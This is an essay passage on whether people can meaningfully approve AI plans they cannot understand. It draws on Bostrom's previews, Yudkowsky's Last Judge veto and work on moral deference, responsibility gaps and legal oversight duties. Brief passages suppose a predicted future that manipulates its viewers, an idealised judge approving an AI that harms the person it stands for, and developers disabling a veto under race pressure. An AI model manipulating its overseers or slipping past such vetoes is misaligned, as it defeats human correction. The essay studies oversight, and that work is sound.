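Bostrom also considers *ratification*, in which people review an AI's plans before they take effect. In his example, the builders first make an AI that only answers questions, and ask it what the main AI would do. The question-answering AI could show them pictures of the future, statistics on well-being and biographies of a few people chosen at random. It could also point out features they had not thought to ask about. If the preview showed a ruined world, they could scrap the main AI and try again.

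A veto based on such a preview protects mainly against errors with obvious results, and less against subtle errors about values. To point out what people would object to, the second AI has to know what they care about, and if the builders could teach it that, they could probably teach the main AI too.

Bostrom also describes how a preview could block good outcomes. Rival groups might agree to let an AI work out what humanity would want on reflection, because each expects the answer to favour its own views. If they could see the answer in advance, the losers might withdraw. People who could keep sending drafts back might also end up with a future that fitted their present tastes too closely and left no room for surprises. On balance he favours a preview with a simple veto, which the reviewer could use only a few times before the builders abandoned the project.

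### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, had already considered a similar veto. He proposes that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where these idealised wishes largely agreed. Before its builders irrevocably started it, they might appoint a *Last Judge*, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the predicted outcome and answer 1 (proceed) or 0 (stop).

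The judge gives such a short answer because if she could send corrections, she would be choosing the future herself. In Yudkowsky's words, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." Repeated vetoes would still let her steer a little, so he would allow about three attempts. Picking one of three outcomes conveys about 1.6 bits of information (one bit is a single yes-or-no answer), while picking one of sixteen conveys four.

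Yudkowsky is unsure whether the past should have a veto over the future. If Americans in 1800 had seen the America of 2000, even most opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects any good distant future to contain something that would horrify people today, because moral standards will have improved. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives two hypothetical cases. In one, ancient Greeks look at the outcome and are appalled that it contains no glorious deaths in combat. In the other, they virtuously refuse to look, and their faulty AI turns their world into paperclips.

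How much a Last Judge helps depends on which futures repel her. Suppose 10 per cent of designs lead to disaster. She rejects 95 per cent of the disasters, but also 40 per cent of the good futures because they shock her. She reviews up to three independent designs, stopping if she approves one. The chance that a disaster goes ahead then falls from 10 per cent to about 0.8 per cent. A good future goes ahead about 90 per cent of the time, and she rejects all three designs about 9 per cent of the time.

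Now suppose that disasters tend to look attractive, so she rejects only 10 per cent of them. The chance that a disaster goes ahead rises to nearly 14 per cent, higher than if nobody had looked. A Last Judge therefore protects best against futures that would repel people of almost any era, such as extinction or universal agony. She helps least when a good future looks shocking or a bad one looks pleasant. Yudkowsky imagines her facing weeping parents whose infants have grown into minds that are no longer human, and wise philosophical arguments that this was right. He writes that if he had to answer ten such questions, he would not get them all right.

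Arbital warns that examining the predicted future may itself be dangerous, because it could contain material that manipulates anyone who looks at it. Yudkowsky says that a veto leaves humanity no worse off, but delay can be risky. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* describes a scenario in which a veto keeps stopping sensible developers, and they disable it because they fear that a rival is about to launch something worse.

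### Taking moral judgements on trust

Someone who cannot tell whether a future is good might take another's word for it. The grid engineer faces a small version of this choice if a human or AI adviser with excellent judgement tells her that it is fair to accept more local power cuts in the north-west in exchange for a lower risk of a national blackout.

Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by taking someone's word for it, but argues that they do not gain moral understanding. Her example is Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to wonder whether eating it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, Eleanor believes a reliable friend who tells her that it is. She may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she does not understand why. Hills argues that to understand why, Eleanor would have to be able to follow an explanation,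 give one in her own words and reach the right conclusion about similar cases. Her friend's word would not help her decide whether wearing leather is also wrong.

Hills thinks people have strong reasons to seek moral understanding instead of deferring, because they need it to justify themselves to others and to do the right thing for the right reasons. If someone in the north-west asks why their street keeps going dark, the engineer owes them a better answer than "my adviser says it is fair". Without moral understanding, she would also struggle to tell whether the trade-off was still fair after conditions changed.

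David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that avoiding harm to others matters more. One of his examples is a person who is too quick to support wars and has a friend who judges them better. If this person relies on his own judgement for the sake of understanding, he is more likely to support an unjust war, and other people will suffer for it. By the same argument, an engineer who knows that her adviser judges fairness better should not risk other people's electricity supply to exercise her own moral judgement.

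Enoch is persuasive about what to do when it is clear who judges better, but often it is not clear. Sarah McGrath, in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), argues that people cannot check moral experts independently, as they can experts in other fields. No event shows whether a trade-off was fair the way an eclipse confirms an astronomer's prediction. Enoch's war supporter could at least notice that he often came to agree with his friend later. The minister would have no such evidence if she could never understand the AI's reasons. She could test it on moral questions that she does understand, but success there might not carry over to shared emotions.

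### What better-informed people would approve

People could ask what they would approve if they were better informed, instead of trusting another judge. Peter Railton developed a version of this idea in *Moral Realism* (1986). On his account, what is good for a person depends on what a fully informed and rational version of him would want him to want in his actual situation. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie does not realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of him who knows all about his condition, would want him to want clear liquids.

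The idea works well here because Lonnie would soon feel better and agree. It is much harder to apply to a choice between whole ways of life. David Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the informed adviser would have to know what each life is like from the inside, but what some lives are like depends on not knowing the others. Someone who had experienced every way of life could not know what it is like to have known only one small religious community. The adviser could forget each life before trying the next, but he would have to remember them all to compare them, and his memories might not accurately capture what each life was like.

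Sobel adds that an adviser with far greater abilities might consider ordinary life so poor that he wishes his actual self dead. A reader's comment on Arbital's page suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the person could gain with enough time and resources, so that he would see the person as misinformed but not hopeless. This might prevent the death wish, but it would also keep the adviser from assessing outcomes beyond human comprehension, which are the ones the minister most needs help with.

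In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati (1995) questions why the adviser's wishes should have authority over the actual person. Having so much information would change the person's character, and her fully informed self might have concerns she does not share. Paul's vampires know far more about being a vampire than any human does, but a human can still reasonably ask why their preferences should decide what she becomes.

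Yudkowsky tries to allow for this with *distance*, his measure of how hard it would be to explain an idealised wish to a person's present self. She would readily agree with a short-distance wish once she heard it, but would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. He suggests that distance should weaken demands to do something much faster than warnings against doing it. If people's unimaginably different future selves were 80 per cent likely to prize cheesecake, the AI should probably stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecake, but it should not fill people's lives with it. This rule would protect people from incomprehensible orders, but would also block good outcomes that only their distant selves could appreciate. Later in the same essay, he is less sure the rule belongs in the AI's initial design.

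Builders could also give the final veto to an idealised person. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* imagines a procedure meant to idealise a man called Steve. The procedure rests on a false assumption about human minds, so it produces a mind importantly different from Steve's. This mind understands the mistake, but because it did not come from a human, it is uncomfortable overruling humans and approves an AI that will hurt Steve. Steve does not object, because he never understood the problem. The story is far-fetched and is meant only to argue against relying on such a veto for safety, but it illustrates how someone can approve an idealised judge who does not represent him.

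### Approving the procedure instead of the result

People often accept a result because they approve of the process that produced it, as when they accept a court's verdict in a case they have not followed. Arbital gives the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, and both would reject a figure in between. But they could agree to program in the rules for weighing evidence and let the AI work out the answer. Yudkowsky could accept turning the world over to wishes he cannot understand, but only if he could understand the reason for doing so.

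To have such a reason, people would need to understand whose wishes the procedure counts. Arbital proposes counting everyone now alive, as a simple boundary that most people could accept. A commenter replies that a rich person might prefer to weight people by their present influence, and that others might want to include the dead or future generations.

They would also need to understand how the procedure settles conflicts, because one detail can decide the result. Arbital's page discusses a bargaining method of Bostrom's in which a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in it. Suppose 1 per cent of people would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as paradise is good. If paradise is worth 1 to the other 99 per cent, the failure of the talks is worth, on average,

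0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the hostile 1 per cent the entire future in return for a promise not to harm anyone. Yudkowsky agreed in a note added in 2023, writing that anyone who might miss this flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement the proposal. Most people would probably have missed it too, since a lottery with equal chances for everyone sounds fair.

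People would also need evidence that the AI follows the procedure they approved. For example, developers could train a system only on texts written before 1800 and see whether the procedure leads it to condemn slavery. If it did not, they would have good reason to distrust either the procedure or the system. Success would be reassuring, but it would not show that the procedure can correct moral mistakes the testers still make.

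Finally, they would need to know what happens if the procedure fails. If people's idealised wishes are too contradictory or unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to call a programmer, suspend its work or shut down rather than guess. People can accept an election result they hate partly because there will be another election. A procedure that settles the future permanently gives them no second chance, so they should demand much stronger evidence before they approve it.

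The health minister could approve a procedure that leaves room to correct a mistake. She might offer the treatment only to adult volunteers, require that doctors be able to reverse it, and let a panel decide each year whether to offer it more widely. She could understand all of these rules without knowing what shared emotion is like. Choosing the panel would be harder. If the treatment makes everyone who receives it enthusiastic, a panel of treated people would always vote to expand it, whether or not it was good for them. Bostrom suggests that when digital minds are enhanced, those that have not yet received an enhancement could study its effects on the few that have, and decide whether to extend it. The minister could likewise appoint untreated people to the panel. The treatment would not have changed their judgement, but they might reject a good one because they could not appreciate what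 it offers.

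## Who answers for an approval given without understanding?

If the health minister's panel approves a treatment that turns out to be harmful, or the grid engineer approves a plan that blacks out the south, people will ask who is responsible. The approver's signature will be the easiest evidence to find. How much responsibility she bears depends on what she was doing when she signed, and medical ethicists have studied that question for decades.

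### Two senses of consent

In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that the term has two meanings. In the first, a patient intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and without others controlling her choice. In the second, a consent is informed if it meets the institution's rules, whatever they are.

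Either can exist without the other. In one of their examples, nineteen-year-old Carol gives a kidney to her injured twin after detailed talks with the surgeons. She authorises the operation in the first sense, but her state requires patients to be 21 to consent to surgery, so her consent does not count in the second. They also describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form could be valid even if the patient had not understood it, as long as a reasonable person would have. *TwiC or treat?*, a later paper on clinical trials, warns that people easily confuse the two senses where regulatory compliance is a major concern.

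Faden and Beauchamp hold that authorising something means taking on some responsibility for it and giving someone else the authority to do it. A patient who merely gives in to her doctor does neither. The engineer's approval always satisfies her company's rule, but it is an authorisation in Faden and Beauchamp's sense only if she understands enough. *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) rejects complete understanding as a standard because nobody could meet it. Patients need to understand the material risks, those a reasonable patient would have to know about to choose between the alternatives.

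A patient can authorise her doctor to make all the decisions. By the same reasoning, the engineer can authorise a plan she cannot understand if she knows she is relying on the planner, roughly how often it fails, how much harm a failure would cause and what the older method would do instead. If nobody has told her the failure rate, or she signs because her manager expects it, she has satisfied the rule without authorising the plan.

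The comparison with medicine fails on who bears the risk. A patient may take a foolish risk because it is her own body, but the engineer takes risks with other people's electricity. However well the engineer understands what she is authorising, she still needs a good reason to impose the risk on them.

*The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011) focuses on whether the two sides in clinical research have dealt with each other fairly, and challenges the idea that consent to the research is valid because it is an autonomous authorisation. By that standard, if the grid company gives the engineer twenty minutes, withholds the test results and marks her down for every rejection, it can hardly use her signature to shift responsibility onto her.

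### The responsibility gap

Perhaps nobody deserves the blame for a bad plan. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that we can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could use them to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing how the machine will behave. If the machine behaves as described, the operator answers for the results; otherwise, the manufacturer does.

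Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from the traffic in the building, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this or prevented all such errors, because the system learns by trial and error. There is a responsibility gap because nobody had enough control to be justly blamed.

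Adding a person to check the machine does not close the responsibility gap. Matthias discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and points out that if an expert could check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program. The grid company has a person checking its planner, but neither she nor anyone else has the expertise to assess the planner's reasons. On his account, she is not responsible for a failure she had no means of foreseeing.

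Matthias also denies that statistics help, because a lift that performs well on average can still make errors. But people often answer for risks they knowingly take. A haulage firm that sends out fifty lorries with worn brakes is responsible for a resulting crash, even though it could not have predicted which lorry would crash. Likewise, directors who adopt the planner knowing that one plan in a hundred is bad are responsible for taking that risk. Matthias thinks society cannot do without learning machines, but the grid company has an older method that works and chose the planner to save money.

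A smaller gap remains if the company tested the planner well and disclosed the risks, but then had a failure that no reasonable test would have revealed. Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody can still have a duty to explain the failure to the public, compensate the people who lost power and change the system. None of these duties requires anyone to have understood the plan. As Matthias notes, societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

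### Blame that falls on the operator

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that, in practice, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, and the reading they used instead was misleading. Managers had also left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired for weeks. Newspapers reported the cause as human error, meaning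 the operators' errors and not the designers'.

Elish finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. All 228 people on board died. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a failed handover can only count as the pilot's failure.

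In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal looked beyond the pilots and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. It found the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. Victims' families had accused Airbus of doing too little to warn airlines about the sensors, and Air France of failing to train its pilots for such an emergency. Both companies said they would appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). The ruling came almost 17 years after the crash and does not refute Elish, who writes mainly about public blame in the first weeks and months.

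Operators do not always get the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients overdoses, the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Operators seem more likely to be blamed when they appear to have had a chance to prevent the accident.

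The grid engineer could easily be blamed for a blackout. She had a veto, time to review the plan, and every number on her screen. Anyone could later point to the line that put most of the reserve in the north-west and ask why she had approved it.

She might try to protect herself by recording what she could not check, but the record could also be used against her. If she wrote that she could not assess the reserve and approved the plan anyway, a lawyer could call that reckless. The record protects her better if somebody senior has to read it and decide whether to go ahead, because that person then shares responsibility for accepting the risk.

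### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the kind of control that would justify holding people responsible, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They were writing mainly about weapons and self-driving cars, and they set two conditions:

- *tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings;
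- *tracing*: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and both can go unmet even when someone does. A planner that strands the reserve in the north-west meets the rule about the total but does not track the company's reason for wanting spare capacity. The engineer doesn't correct this by signing the plan unless she notices the problem. Staff could check for tracking by adapting Lumbroso's test of records. They would make one region's need for emergency power more urgent and see whether the plan changes to meet it.

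Tracing leads to a different person. The engineer may know too little about the planner's limits to satisfy the tracing requirement, but the head of operations could qualify if she has studied the tests, knows in which conditions the planner is weak and has agreed to answer for its use. The company should decide who will take this role before the planner goes into service. If nobody knows enough to take it, the company has a good reason not to use the planner yet.

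The theory leaves open whose reasons the system should track. A planner could respond perfectly to the company's wish to save money and hardly at all to the wishes of people in the north-west, who bear the extra local power cuts and had no part in designing or using the planner.

### Can public power be legitimate if nobody understands its decisions?

Those residents have a particularly strong complaint if a public authority runs the grid. John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that governments endanger their own legitimacy when they rely on algorithms that people cannot understand. His argument is roughly as follows:

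1. Public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the procedures that produce them and can understand those procedures.
2. Opaque algorithms leave people less room to do either.
3. Reliance on them therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's case against rule by experts. Estlund accepts that some people may know best how to govern, but denies that this gives them the right to govern, because others could reasonably refuse to accept their authority. Danaher therefore holds that accuracy alone does not give the planner the right to decide. He considers resisting such systems and accommodating them, and doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

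One reply is that most public decisions would already fail his test. Legislators vote on bills they have not read in full, and few citizens could follow the economic models that a central bank uses to set interest rates. Citizens can, however, understand who has the power, what aims and limits they have set, and how to remove them. A parliament could set a maximum number of power cuts for each region, require the operator to publish the figures and give residents a right of appeal. Residents could then contest the planner's effects without following its calculations.

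However, a central banker can explain her reasons to a committee and her critics can hire economists to challenge them, while nobody can explain or challenge the planner's reasons. The reply works best where people mainly care about the pattern of results, as they do with electricity. It works much less well for a prison sentence or a refusal of asylum, where the person affected can fairly demand to know why the state decided against her, and an official who approved the machine's recommendation without understanding it could not tell her.

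### Designing oversight around distrust

Even a well-designed right of appeal is worth little if the people who hear appeals are incompetent or biased. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, therefore proposes that institutions not take the quality of their human overseers for granted. He borrows the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argues that democracies become trustworthy by building distrust into their design, for example through regular elections and independent courts.

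Laux distinguishes overseers who can influence a decision before it is made, such as the engineer, from those who review or correct it afterwards, such as auditors. Either kind may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. He offers six principles, mainly for public bodies. The grid operator could apply them as follows.

| Principle | What the grid operator might do |
|---|---|
| Justification | Test whether the engineers' vetoes make the results better, and explain in writing why it uses the planner |
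| Periodical mandates | Change its outside auditors every few years |
| Collective decisions | Have several people judge each plan |
| Limited competence of institutions | Divide the checking between separate bodies, so that none has unlimited power |
| Justiciability and accountability | Let people harmed by a plan appeal, complain or sue |
| Transparency | Publish how the oversight works, how well the engineers do and which AI tools they use |

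The principles sometimes conflict. New auditors are less likely to have grown close to the developer, but they know less about the planner. Laux expects his principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence.

When several engineers review a plan, the benefit depends on the voting rule. Suppose each engineer independently rejects 60 per cent of bad plans and 5 per cent of good ones, as before, so that one engineer's veto adds about 0.25 units a night. If three engineers decide by majority, they reject about 65 per cent of bad plans and fewer than 1 per cent of good ones, which adds about 0.32. Two engineers also add about 0.32 if either can block a plan, because they reject 84 per cent of bad plans, though they reject more good ones than the three do. Two people can therefore gain from pooling their judgements if each has a veto and bad plans do enough harm, although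 Laux considers two too few to gain much.

As with other combined checks, this gain disappears if the engineers all miss the same faults. Extra signatures may even make matters worse, because each engineer can assume that the others have looked carefully.

### What the law demands

Laws differ on how much an approver must understand. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training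 and authority.

The Act classes AI safety components in the electricity supply as high-risk, so Article 14 might cover the grid planner. If it does, the engineer would have to know what the planner can and cannot do and what its output means, but the article would not clearly require her to know why it produced tonight's plan. Laux, who studied the draft Act, found little guidance on how to make oversight effective and no requirement to test whether overseers are competent.

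These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. The National Law Review reported that this law entered into force in July 2026. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

European data protection law addresses decisions that a person makes in name only. With some exceptions, people have a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect them. Because of the word "solely", an organisation could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommended. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan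 after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA would not fully explain how it had calculated the score.

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not made. The rule covers decisions about individuals based on their personal data, so it would not apply to a plan for power stations, but the same reasoning fits the engineer's case well. If she approves whatever the planner produces, the planner's output is in effect the decision, and the people who built and adopted the planner should answer for it.

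Company law deals with a similar problem, because directors regularly approve documents that other people wrote. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a statute protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers or outside experts. The directors must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. Like Hardwig's layperson, directors need good reasons to trust the expert, but they do not have to be able to reproduce the expert's analysis.

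The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. They had relied largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and had not read the merger agreement. The statute also refers to experts as persons, so a grid company's directors probably could not claim the planner as their expert, though they could more plausibly rely on the engineers who had tested it.

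An Australian judge set a stricter standard in *ASIC v Healey* (2011), known as the Centro case. The directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had approved accounts that listed about 2 billion Australian dollars of short-term debt as long-term. The directors said they had relied on managers and outside auditors, who had also missed the error. Justice Middleton held that directors must read the accounts themselves and understand them well enough to compare them with what they already know about the company. These directors knew about the debts and did not need specialist accounting skills to notice that the accounts misclassified them.

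Under both approaches, directors may rely on experts but can be liable if they do not use their own judgement. In Australia, directors must also themselves understand the accounts to some degree, however good their advisers are.

These rules apply more directly to the board that adopted the planner than to an employee who approves its plans, but the Centro case suggests a fair standard for her too. She knew where the reserve was and how little extra power the lines to the south could carry. If she had time to connect the two facts and did not, it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible for the blackout. It would be unreasonable for a court or regulator to blame her for failing to understand calculations that nobody understands, because that would in effect impose the strict rule against approving anything she does not understand.
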